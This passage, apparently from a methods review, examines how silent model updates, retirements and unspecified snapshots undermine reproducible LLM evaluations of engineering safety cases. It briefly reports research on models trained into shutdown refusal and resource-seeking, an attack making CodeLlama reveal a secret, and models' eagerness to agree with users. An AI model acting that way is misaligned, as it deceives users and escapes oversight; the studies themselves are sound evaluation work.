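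Using a dated snapshot doesn't remove all variation either. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, gave one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average performance followed daily and weekly cycles. They used a single task, so the pattern may be weaker or absent on others. Still, a researcher who runs one prompt on Monday morning and another on Saturday night can't rule out timing as a cause of any difference between them. Alternating the two prompts within the same hour removes this problem without extra runs.

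### What providers tell their users

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on what they disclose about changes after release. They used 29 questions about public documents and what the service returns to users. The average score was 44 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

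All nine providers offer versioned names, but only five document a snapshot as fixed. Two publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Seven companies offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs on. Anyone who tests a model through its chatbot, as Sivakumar and colleagues did, therefore can't name the exact version.

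No provider lets outsiders check that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety report. A dated model name in the reply is only the provider's claim about which model answered. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but developers request snapshots by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't state in the report which snapshot it tested. Independent tests could partly make up for this, but the terms of service of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

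Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models. Downloadable weights don't ensure that a name always refers to the same model, because a host can run the same weights at a different numerical precision. Of the seven, only Together AI discloses the precision for each model. It runs gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in a compressed 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose what format it uses for the same model. Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher who records the code can later request exactly the same version.

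The scorecard measures disclosure, not drift, so a provider with a poor score may rarely change its models. One person did all the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so it is unclear how closely an independent second rater would have agreed.

### Why five cases make a poor drift detector

Researchers who can't rely on announcements can rerun their reference cases from time to time and look for changes. This works badly with five cases, as the survey figures for GPT-3.5 show. If an unchanged model gives a different answer to 2.8 to 7.0 per cent of questions on a rerun, at least one of five answers will change in 13 to 30 per cent of reruns, so a researcher who treats any change as drift will often raise a false alarm. If the provider has switched to a version that changes 27 per cent of the answers, all five will still stay the same about 21 per cent of the time, and the researcher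 will miss the switch. These figures are for multiple-choice answers. Safety cases vary more from run to run, so a real change is harder to tell from noise.

Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through Anthropic's website, running each prompt three to five times. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day and one that failed a test the next, and they suggest that the infrastructure had silently changed. But they also found prompts that passed in one run and failed in another. If each of 25 prompts has a 98 per cent chance of passing and the model never changes, the chance that at least one passes on the first day and fails on the second is 39 per cent, even with only one run a day, so their observation fits ordinary noise and a silent change equally well.

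Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows a method from laboratory measurement. The researcher first runs a *null test*, sampling the same model twice and checking that the measured difference is about zero. The researcher then creates drift of known strength and checks how much of it the test detects. A researcher who finds no change also reports how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan writes that earlier studies of deployed models did not report this limit, including one by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name and got opposite results.

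Kaplan created the drift by training two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested for changes in behaviour such as seeking extra resources or refusing to be shut down. Each of these two traits had 30 questions, each in six wordings, which Kaplan counted as 30 independent items rather than 180. This design reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. More of the noise came from the models' own variation than from the model acting as judge.

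In Kaplan's study, an overall score across all the traits would have missed the drift, because the change was concentrated in a few of them. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its answers showed almost no drift until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A drift test run at one setting may therefore miss a change that appears at another. The study covered the deliberate training of two small models, so the effect may differ in size when providers update large ones.

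Extra runs are more useful for detecting drift than for generalising, because drift is measured on the same cases before and after a possible change, so the differences between cases cancel out. Suppose five safety cases each have an 80 per cent chance of being acceptable. With one run of each before and after, the difference in the acceptance rate has a standard error of 25 percentage points. With 20 runs of each, the standard error falls to 6 points, and a drop of 20 points would be clear. The runs should be spread over a week or more in case performance varies by time of day or day of the week.

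Even so, a change that affects only infusion pumps won't show up in a set without any. The researcher also needs the 20 baseline runs from before the change, and can't collect them afterwards unless the old snapshot is still available. Saving many outputs when a study is first done takes little effort and avoids this second problem, but human raters have to score the old and new outputs together, in mixed order, or a shift in their standards could look like model drift.

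### How much notice providers give before retirement

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, compiled the retirement policies of three large providers and their recent shutdowns.

| Provider | Notice the provider promises | A recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | o1-preview: 91 days, shut down in July 2025 |
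| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude 3 Haiku: 60 days, shut down in April 2026 |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: postponed from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |

These are only promises to give notice before shutting a model down, and dated snapshots can be shut down too. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down o3-deep-research and its June 2025 snapshot on 23 July. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of retired models, but that helps other researchers only if Anthropic gives them access.

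OpenAI listed GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers used to recreate published safety cases, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. A team repeating those tests will have to use a successor and may not be able to copy the settings. For example, OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature on GPT-6 Astra, so they can't run it at temperature 0. Other hosts sometimes keep a model for longer. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, according to Abraham and Bucknall. However, a host may add its own filters, as Microsoft's Azure does to OpenAI's models, so a model with the same name may give different results.

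Kim also studied how software projects cope with retirement by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for changes that replaced a retired model. The search found 5,139 matching changes, 3,933 of them for models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and judged only 62 per cent to be real migrations, so Kim reweighted the results. An estimated 82 per cent of the migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date.

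The two checkers classed 40 per cent of the late migrations as repairs and 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, so it doesn't follow that 82 per cent of the applications broke. The search terms also included the error message that appears when a model no longer exists, which probably made repairs easier to find than quiet, timely replacements.

Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building applications, about 13 per cent of the migrations were late, compared with 89 per cent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. In Kim's regression on individual code changes, the effect is strong (p < 0.001), but all changes that concern the same retirement share a notice period, so they aren't independent evidence. The link is weaker (p = 0.06) in the analysis that counts each retirement once,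 which has 13 data points. Notice isn't the whole explanation, since 97 per cent of the migrations from gpt-4-vision-preview were late despite 183 days of warning.

In about 8 per cent of the real migrations, the failure went unnoticed because the software had turned the error into an empty result or a plausible answer. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every picture. A tool that drafts hazard analyses could fail in the same way, and a reader could mistake an empty list of hazards for a finding that there are none.

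Most projects also replaced the model without measuring what else changed. Only 4.5 per cent of the messages describing the changes mention an evaluation or a test suite, and 11 per cent of the code changes add a check. A company that uses a model for safety work can compare the old and new models during the notice period, while both are still available. Sixty days is enough time to run every reference case 20 times on both, though perhaps not for engineers to read all the results.

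## Reproduction attempts: repeating published studies

Researchers who try to reproduce a published result depend on the material the original team published, and the original model may no longer be available. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun experiments from two leading software engineering conferences, ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024.

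### From 85 papers to five

Of the 425 papers at ICSE, 78 tested language models. The team added seven from ASE, all with an ACM badge, because it expected badged papers to come with better material. Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Five of the 18 were fit to rerun. The team partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none.

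Five researchers divided up the 18 studies and packed each working experiment into a container, which bundles a program with the other software it needs. A colleague checked every change. The researchers planned 30 reruns per study, with a spending limit of $500. One pass of a code translation experiment cost about $30, so they reran it 15 times.

The researchers used a *Bayesian bootstrap* to decide whether a published score fitted the reruns. This method keeps every score and gives each a random weight instead of drawing new samples. They drew 10,000 sets of weights, calculated the percentiles of the weighted scores for each set, and averaged them across the sets. They considered a published score likely to be reproducible if it fell within the 95 per cent range between the averaged 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

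This range describes where single runs fall, so it can't extend beyond the lowest and highest rerun, which makes full reproduction a strict standard. If the model hasn't changed and the published score comes from one run, that run and the 30 reruns are 31 draws from the same distribution, and the published score will be the highest or lowest about 6 per cent of the time (2/31). If a study reports 32 unrelated scores, all of them will lie within the range of their reruns only about 12 per cent of the time. The absence of any full reproduction is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the size of some of the gaps.

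### What the reruns showed

The table gives one score from each study, and the verdicts take all of a study's scores into account.

| Task | Measure | Published | 95% range of reruns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs | Correct translations | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Describing PHP code in words | BLEU | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | Equivalent to the reference, first attempt | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% | Not reproduced |
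| Finding security flaws | Precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing system logs | Edit-distance score, Hadoop logs | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

In *Lost in Translation*, Pan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate 200 Python programs into each of four other languages, and counted a translation as correct only if it compiled, ran and passed the tests. For programs written in Go, the published success rate was 85.5 per cent, while the reruns gave 50.1 to 54.5 per cent. No rerun from either language exceeded 56 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap.

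The model may not explain it either. Pan and colleagues had not named a snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version that wrapped its programs in formatting symbols in Chen and colleagues' study. If the translation scripts left such symbols in, correct programs would have failed to compile. The team also had to rebuild the software that compiles and runs five programming languages, and a small difference there could have the same effect. Counting how many of the failed reruns were compilation errors would help separate these explanations.

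The code description experiment comes from Ahmed and colleagues' *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts* (2023). Their baseline prompt contained a few worked examples similar to the code in question. Their method added facts that an ordinary program had extracted from the code, such as the role of each variable. The BLEU scores below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Language | Baseline, published | New method, published | New method, median of reruns | New method ahead in the reruns? |
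|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 16.68 | 16.96 | 19.24 | Slightly |
| Python | 15.01 | 16.38 | 15.03 | No |
| PHP | 18.48 | 19.99 | 16.82 | No |

The method's advantage reversed in Python and PHP, the two languages where it had been statistically significant (p < 0.01). It remained only in Java, where the original study had found no significant advantage (p = 0.95). All three published gains were below the 2 points that Ahmed and colleagues considered likely to matter to human readers. Their larger gains, of up to 5.1 points in the same comparison, came from code-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had withdrawn, so nobody could check them. The rerun also involved some guesswork, because the published material didn't explain how to enable the method.

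In the security study, the researchers ran one prompt set-up 30 times on the same model. Precision, the share of flagged code that really had a flaw, ranged from 50 to 82 per cent, while accuracy stayed between 50 and 54 per cent. Precision probably varied more because the model flagged very little code. The highest precision, 82.35 per cent, is what 14 correct flags out of 17 would give, and with so few flags one more mistake changes the figure by several points. The published 75.2 per cent lies inside the range, but the range is so wide that this is weak support for the original finding.

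Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose a similar standard for studies in which models label texts. They count a repetition as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, for instance if its score is within two standard deviations of the published average. This works well when runs barely differ, as when Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs on a task about political advertising.

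When raters score safety cases from 1 to 5, accepting any repetition within two standard deviations of the original average would be too lenient. With an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs, any score between 1.8 and 4.2 would pass. Comparing averages over many runs would narrow this range, but only if the original team had published its scores for each run.

In the text-search study, only five of 26 scores fell inside the range, although the general trends were the same. In the log parser study, 25 of 32 did, and most of the rest were close.

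### What went wrong

Of the 85 papers, 35 published no code or data, and another 15 published too little to reconstruct the experiment. Eight identified the model only by a general term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". The table shows the problems in the 18 studies whose material had looked complete; some studies had several.

| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 |
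| Unspecified versions of supporting software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Withdrawn model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Withdrawn outside service | 1 |

Model withdrawal and failing to fix a model snapshot are both problems specific to hosted models. Ten of the 18 studies didn't fix a snapshot in their code, so their experiments could run normally on a newer model and give different results. Angermeir and colleagues count only withdrawn models as specific to commercial language models, since the other causes also affect ordinary software research. But the table lists obstacles to running an experiment, and using the wrong model usually isn't one.

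Authors can prevent this by naming the snapshot, but the name is of little use once the provider withdraws the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) raises the same concern about medical papers that correctly report the model, version, date and prompts.

ACM's badges did not reliably indicate which studies would run. About half of the papers with the badge for reusable material had incomplete, broken or poorly documented material a year later. Most of the material itself had not changed, so the cause may be lenient reviewing or changes in the surrounding software. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), an analysis of 640 papers, also found that badges don't consistently guarantee that code runs.

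These attempts show that scores were hard to recover about a year after publication, but not why. The team had to guess the model snapshot for three of the five studies, and for a fourth it knew the original snapshot's date but used a later one. All the models came from one provider. The team chose not to ask the original authors for help because it thought this might bias the results. Some authors could probably have supplied the missing files, so the figure of five in 69 reflects what outsiders can do with public material.

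Five studies are also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, zero full reproductions in five would be compatible with a true rate of full reproduction of up to 52 per cent, by the exact interval used earlier for success rates.

All five studies concern software and used programs to do the scoring, so any conclusion about safety cases or hazard analyses is an inference. Studies that rely on expert ratings are probably harder to repeat, though how much harder is unknown. A second team would need raters who apply the scale as the first raters did, and the two experts who rated defeaters often disagreed with each other.

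### A repetition that came close

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) were more successful. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, they repeated a study in which models repair faulty Python programs after receiving feedback, such as the output of a failed test. They reused the original team's faulty programs, feedback and scoring scripts, and ran the Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot before its deprecation date. GPT-4o repaired 55.55 per cent of the programs, against 56.4 per cent in the original study, and Claude repaired 60.2 per cent, against 60.8 per cent.

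The individual scores moved more than these averages. On one set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate with test output as feedback fell from 85.6 to 78.7 per cent, a difference of about 11 problems. Test output had been the best kind of feedback on that set, but in the repetition it came just behind a bare request to fix the code. The standard prompt tied for first among seven versions in the original and came fifth in the repetition, although the seven scores were within about 5 points of each other both times. Lalonde and colleagues attribute the deviations to ordinary variation between runs. This is plausible, but readers can't check it because only one score was published per set-up. Results that depend on rankings this close are the least likely to be reproduced.

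The replication team had to drop one of the original research questions because the first team had not published which 100 tasks it had drawn at random for that question, or the tests for them. Using new tasks and tests would have introduced further differences between the studies.

A further experiment used 50 Java tasks, which is closer to what ACM calls replication. Giving the model test output was again no better than the request alone. The model repaired 82 per cent of the programs with test output and 86 per cent without it, which is not a significant difference. But the Java experiment also used a smaller model, shorter test messages and faults that a language model had inserted, so the programming language is only one possible reason for the result.

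### An audit ten weeks later

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) checks its author's own study. Eight models each read a set of prompts two to five times, listing the parts of each prompt, such as rules and conditions, every time. Sarkar compared each model's lists for the same prompt in pairs, scoring each pair by the share of all their parts that appeared in both. The models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, so some gave nearly the same list every time and others didn't.

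Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July the hosting service withdrew four of the eight models. Sarkar queried the service again on 17 August and examined seven claims and assumptions from the study.

| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Holds: it came last in 99% of bootstrap samples of the prompts |
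| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent model | Unsupported: it came first in 68% of samples, and its score rests on three prompts |
| The ranking doesn't depend on how repeated measurements are merged | Four of the eight models' results change under another reasonable rule |
| Results settle after a certain number of runs | True early for 50 or 80 of 98 cases, depending on how one setting is read |
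| Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu are inaccessible | Withdrawn: the testing program's 60-second limit had probably cut them off |
| A consistent answer is a correct one | Unsupported: the two rankings differ |
| The study can be rerun | No, because half of the models are gone |

Only the claim about the worst model held up. Sarkar chose the seven items, so one in seven does not estimate how often published claims hold. But every failure came from an ordinary decision that a reader of the finished paper could easily miss. For example, some prompts had gone through the same model in more than one round of testing, and Sarkar had kept the results from the round with the larger budget. Keeping the earliest results instead would also have been reasonable, but it lowers the share of perfectly consistent cases from 27.6 to 20.5 per cent.

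If a safety case generator gives consistent results when rerun, that does not show the results are correct. Mistral-large-3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral-3 (0.80 against 0.77), but it found 84 per cent of the parts that the prompts had explicitly marked, while the smaller model found 94 per cent. A model can also leave the same hazard out of every run.

The study used open models, so a researcher with suitable hardware may still be able to download and run them. But the hosted set-up is gone, and Sarkar couldn't verify which weights the service had been running.

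### Keeping the raw outputs

Sarkar could still check much of the study because 293 raw outputs had survived. From these files, and without calling a model, Sarkar recalculated how the lists differed, how quickly the results settled and how many of the marked parts each model had found. Sarkar says half of the paper would have been uncheckable if only the summary spreadsheets had remained. The option to save outputs was added late, and no record remains of how the lists from one of the eight models, gpt-oss:20b, differed from each other.

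*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) follows this practice more thoroughly. It includes its scripts and a single file logging every model call, so anyone can regenerate the reported numbers without paying for new calls. It also records which model each alias pointed to during the study; for instance, gemini-flash-latest pointed to gemini-3.5-flash in July 2026.

Stored outputs are even more useful when people do the scoring, because readers are most likely to dispute the scores. If the full texts are available, two new engineers could rate the 32 safety cases that GPT-4 wrote for the X-ray machine and the tyre-noise detector, and show how much the verdict "moderately correct" depended on the original raters. The texts must include the links between nodes, which were missing from the generated cases that Ikhwantri and Marijan analysed.

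Confidentiality can limit reproduction. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately omits the raw prompts and responses and provides cleaned data instead, so readers can verify the calculations but can't repeat the exchanges with the model. A company that tests a model on its own safety cases may have to do the same. Readers could then check the average rating but not whether each output deserved the rating it received.

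Even with a complete archive, researchers can study only the prompts and systems it contains. To learn what the same model would have written for a differently worded prompt or another system, such as an infusion pump, they need access to the model.

### Models with downloadable weights

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that researchers should use models with downloadable weights whenever they can. They describe three problems with closed models such as ChatGPT in a browser:

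- **Version:** the provider can change or withdraw the model.
- **Credit:** users deal with a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, filters and web search, and can't tell which component produced a result.
- **Information:** users see the text but usually not the probabilities behind it or the model's internal state.

Downloaded weights largely solve all three problems, at least for tests of how a model performs. A researcher can keep a copy of the file, run the model without any extra components and read off the probability of every possible next token. Crediting the model for the work of other components is a serious problem in tests on published safety cases, because a chatbot that can search the web might find the paper containing the reference case.

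Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the cost of renting a suitable graphics processor at $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models they tested, but they still found models with at least 70 billion parameters difficult and expensive to run locally. Researchers can rent access to these larger models from a hosting company. As Sarkar's case shows, the host can withdraw them too, so researchers should also save the weights.

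Repeating a study with the same model version can still give a different result if the prompt is worded differently. Pan and colleagues ran CodeGeeX, a model built for translating code, on their own processors. It solved 25.6 per cent of its developers' test problems with the developers' prompt template, which supplies parts of the finished translation, but only 0.02 per cent with the template that Pan and colleagues considered realistic. Two teams using identical weights could therefore publish opposite conclusions, each based on results that can be reproduced exactly.

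Open weights make extra runs easier, but they don't add any reference cases. Contamination may also remain, because most developers who release weights don't release the training data. Michaelov and colleagues name three model families that come with their training data: Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. With one of these, researchers could search the training text for the reference case before using it. Michaelov and colleagues also stress that openness can't make the test cases relevant or the scores valid.

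The hardest objection to relying on open models is that an engineering company planning to use one of the strongest hosted models wants to know how that product performs, and a perfectly repeatable result on a weaker open model may not show this. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers can't reliably compare closed models, so a reported lead is not by itself a good reason to choose one. They accept closed models for showing that a task is possible, for producing answers that anyone can verify, as an upper benchmark for open models that may change over time, and for studying how deployed products affect people.

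Testing only open models is too restrictive for safety engineering, where the question is often about a deployed product. A dated test of a hosted model, with its outputs saved, is still evidence about that product at that time. Researchers can also run the same prompts and reference cases on an open model, so that other teams can repeat that part of the study exactly. About half of the 85 conference papers did not do this. If adding a hazard list improves the safety cases from both models, the finding doesn't depend on a single provider's product, but if it helps only the hosted model, the finding may not hold for the next snapshot.

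## Reviews of published papers, and the guidelines that followed

Reviewers can cover many more studies by reading papers than by rerunning experiments. Reading lets them count how often a weakness appears, but not measure how much it changed the results. Two reviews based on reading alone appeared in 2026, and other researchers have published advice on avoiding the weaknesses.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

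*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 34 of the papers, researchers used a model for security work, such as finding flaws in code. The other 38 were about the security or safety of the models themselves.

Fifteen reviewers looked for nine pitfalls. Two of them labelled each paper independently, then discussed their differences. A group of ten decided the hardest cases. Every paper had at least one pitfall. The table shows the five most common, and the counts include papers where a pitfall was only partly or probably present.

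| Pitfall | What the reviewers looked for | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | Clear or probable contamination | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Conclusions about models that nobody had tested | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | Inputs too long for the model, so that part is cut off | 24 | 10 |
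| Prompt sensitivity | One prompt for all models and experiments, or a prompt too vague for the task | 23 | 5 |

Model ambiguity was fully present in 53 papers (73.6 per cent) and partly present in nine. Prompt sensitivity affected 23 papers (31.9 per cent), although the conference slides by Evertz and colleagues give 20.

The prompt figure probably understates how many studies left wording untested. A study that tried eight prompting strategies with one wording of each might not count as having a fixed prompt, even though it never tested a different wording. Using the same prompt for every model can still be reasonable, because tuning a separate prompt for each one favours the model that researchers spend the most time on.

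Evertz and colleagues repeated a study on detecting hateful tweets to show why the exact model matters. They ran it on three OpenAI snapshots, because the original paper had named the model only as GPT-4. The published percentages imply a test of 416 tweets, 156 of them labelled hateful.

| Snapshot | Accuracy | Hateful tweets found (of 156) | Other tweets wrongly flagged (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|
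| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 128 | 19 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 64 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 96 | 13 |

The second snapshot found exactly half as many hateful tweets as the first. The two later models seem to have applied a stricter definition, under which an insult has to incite hatred or violence to count as hate. A model judge that scores safety cases could similarly change its standards when its provider updates it. But OpenAI sold these snapshots as three different models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1), so the experiment shows that a reader learns little from the name "GPT-4". It doesn't measure how far one alias drifts.

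They also measured the effect of data leakage by training a model on part of its own test set. Including 20 per cent of the test data in training raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. The model was trained on those examples ten times, a much heavier exposure than one published safety case would get in a vast training text. The effect on a safety case test would therefore probably be smaller.

### Models as research tools

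Gomes and colleagues reviewed 50 software engineering studies in which researchers used a model as a tool, for example to classify bug reports or to choose papers for a literature review. For 30 of the 69 such tasks in these studies (43.5 per cent), the researchers mentioned at least one threat to validity that came from using the model.

The review counted 33 mentions of threats. Ten were about wrong classifications or labels. Errors in selecting items, unreliable text or data written by the model, and bias when the model acted as an evaluator had four mentions each. Only three mentions were about prompt wording. Two were about dependence on a particular model, both in the same paper, although ChatGPT accounted for 38 of the 62 uses of a model.

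Researchers used a model as an evaluator in 13 tasks and mentioned a model-related threat in only five of them. This finding is relevant to tests of models on safety cases, because many engineering studies use models as judges. The 43.5 per cent figure doesn't carry over to these tests, because a model's mistakes in labelling bug reports damage the researchers' data, whereas its mistakes in writing a safety case are what the researchers are trying to measure.

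Gomes and colleagues counted only threats that the researchers had stated explicitly. They would therefore have recorded prompt wording as a threat for a team that mentioned it in one sentence and tested nothing, but not for a team that tried three prompts and published all the scores without calling wording a threat.

### What a threats paragraph can do

Most empirical software engineering papers have a section called "Threats to validity". In one that the review quotes, researchers wrote that GPT-4 gave different results when they rephrased the prompt. This is useful to know, but readers can't tell whether the results changed by one point or by twenty.

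A threats paragraph can help readers see which conclusions to treat with caution and help the next team decide what to test, but it doesn't measure or remove any threat. Suppose a team reports an average rating of 2.5 and adds that the result may depend on the prompt's wording. The average is as uncertain as it was without that caveat. If the team instead tried five wordings and reported that their averages ran from 2.3 to 3.6, readers would know roughly how much the wording matters. The team could also limit its claim to the one prompt it used.

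Baltes and colleagues warn that lists of generic threats, such as model bias and contamination, leave reviewers unable to tell which threats affected a particular study. They cite critics who call many threats sections "laundry-lists". They give ClassEval, a programming test whose developers matched each threat with a countermeasure, as a better example. For instance, the developers tried out prompts on tasks that did not count towards the score, to limit the effect of prompt choice.

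### Guidelines for software engineering research

Sallou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Silence*, were among the first to propose guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models. They were concerned about closed models, data leakage and reproducibility. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, last revised in June 2026, are much more detailed. Twenty-two researchers wrote them, citing both the security review and the reproduction attempts by Angermeir and colleagues as evidence of the problem.

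The eight guidelines cover declaring how the study used a model, the model's version and settings, the prompts and surrounding software, records of each session, benchmarks and metrics, an open model for comparison, human validation, and limitations. Each separates what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. The table applies them to tests on expert-written artefacts.

| Threat | Must | Should | What makes it hard here |
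|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Publish the prompts and say which model received which | Explain how the prompts developed and vary them to test sensitivity | Raters have to read the output of every extra wording |
| Few reference cases | Discuss how far the results generalise | Justify the choice of cases and report the spread of results | Experts take a long time to write a case, and companies keep theirs private |
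| Changed or withdrawn model | Report the version, settings and dates | Add a model with downloadable weights and share full session records | A second model doubles the reading |
| Raters who disagree | Define what the raters judge and share any new rating scale | Use several experts and report their agreement | Agreement on engineering judgements is often low |

The "must" items are mostly about disclosure, while better methods are mostly "should" items. The guidelines also set no minimum number of reference cases. A team could test one prompt wording once on four safety cases, disclose this clearly, and meet every requirement, so meeting the requirements is little indication of strong evidence. Baltes and colleagues have a good reason to be lenient. They don't want reviewers to reject a study for failing to do the impossible, and a rule demanding many runs could exclude studies that depend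 on a few busy experts.

The procedure for raters is the hardest item to meet. Experts divide the outputs into batches that each take one to three hours to rate. Two or three of them rate the first batch together and write down rules for their decisions. They then rate each new batch independently, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and improve the rules. Once agreement has stayed high for two or three batches, one rater can continue alone.

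The target is a *Krippendorff's alpha* above 0.8. Alpha is a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle ordered scales and more than two raters. If a safety case takes half an hour to read, a group that takes three hours to read contains only six. One disagreement is then 17 per cent of the group, so alpha for a single group is mostly noise. The two experts who rated defeaters had kappas no higher than 0.44, so a team rating safety cases may never agree well enough for one rater to take over.

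The guidelines are based on expert discussion, and nobody has yet shown that studies following them are easier to reproduce. Researchers do seem interested in them, since the programme of ESEIW (2026), a group of software engineering research events in Munich, included a half-day tutorial on them in October.

### Advice from defence testing

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) addresses people who test equipment for the US military, where official guidance calls for designed experiments. In a designed experiment, the tester decides beforehand which conditions (factors) to vary, and varies their values (levels) systematically so that the effect of each factor can be separated from the others. For example, prompt wording could be a factor with five levels, and the choice of model a factor with two.

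For prompts, O'Brien suggests factors such as typing errors, jargon and false assumptions. There are soon too many combinations to test, so testers have to choose the ones that matter most for their users. They should keep the system fixed during a test and repeat the test whenever the system is updated, so they need a reusable set of cases and prompts.

Pass-or-fail scoring adds two conditions. The trials must be independent, so a researcher can start a new session for every run to keep earlier prompts from influencing later answers. The trials must also be interchangeable, meaning that each is an equivalent attempt at the same kind of task. Reference cases for very different systems hardly meet this second condition.

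O'Brien also recommends questions to which the right answer is "no" or "I don't know", because training can make a model too eager to agree with its user. An engineering version would give the model a description of the press that mentions no fault tree or test results, and ask for a complete safety case. A good answer would leave the evidence undeveloped rather than cite a fault tree that doesn't exist. A rater could check this in a few minutes.

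For complex tasks, O'Brien prefers a jury of human experts to a model judge, because the model makes errors of its own. This is sound advice for safety cases, but it makes raters' time the scarcest resource. O'Brien's article surveys other people's research without new experiments, so it gives no figures for how much each factor matters.

### A plan for eight reference cases

Suppose a team has eight reference cases of about 25 nodes each. It wants to know how often a hosted model, given a system description and a list of hazards, writes a safety case that engineers would accept as a first draft. It could proceed as follows.

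1. **Split the cases.** The team draws two cases at random for developing the prompt and keeps the other six for scoring. An engineer who has not read the reference cases writes the system descriptions.
2. **Settle the content of the prompt.** Using only the two development cases, the team decides what the prompt should supply and ask for.
3. **Fix the wordings.** Five engineers each write the request in their own words. Another engineer checks that all five ask for the same thing, and nobody edits them afterwards.
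4. **Choose the models.** The team uses a dated snapshot of the hosted model and one model with downloadable weights.
5. **Run the prompts.** Each model answers each wording three times for each of the six cases, in a new session and without web search. The team alternates between the models and finishes within a few days.
6. **Save everything.** This includes the prompts, settings, dates and complete outputs, with the links between nodes.
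7. **Write down the scoring rule.** The team does this before anyone reads an output for the six cases.

For the open model, the team should save the exact file, because versions with the same name can behave differently. Evertz and colleagues attacked CodeLlama 7b, a small programming model, to make it reveal a secret. With the model's numbers stored in 8-bit form, the attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time on a version run through the program Ollama and 63 per cent on a version from another distributor, TheBloke.

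Step 5 produces 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 180 outputs. Generating them takes little effort, but at half an hour per output, two raters who both read everything would spend 90 hours each. The team can use the variance formula to decide what to leave out. The table uses the same illustrative variances as before, for scores between 0 and 1, and gives the standard error of one model's average over the six cases.

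| Wordings | Runs rated per wording | Outputs to read, both models | Hours per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 180 | 90 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 1 | 36 | 18 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 3 | 36 | 18 | 0.139 |
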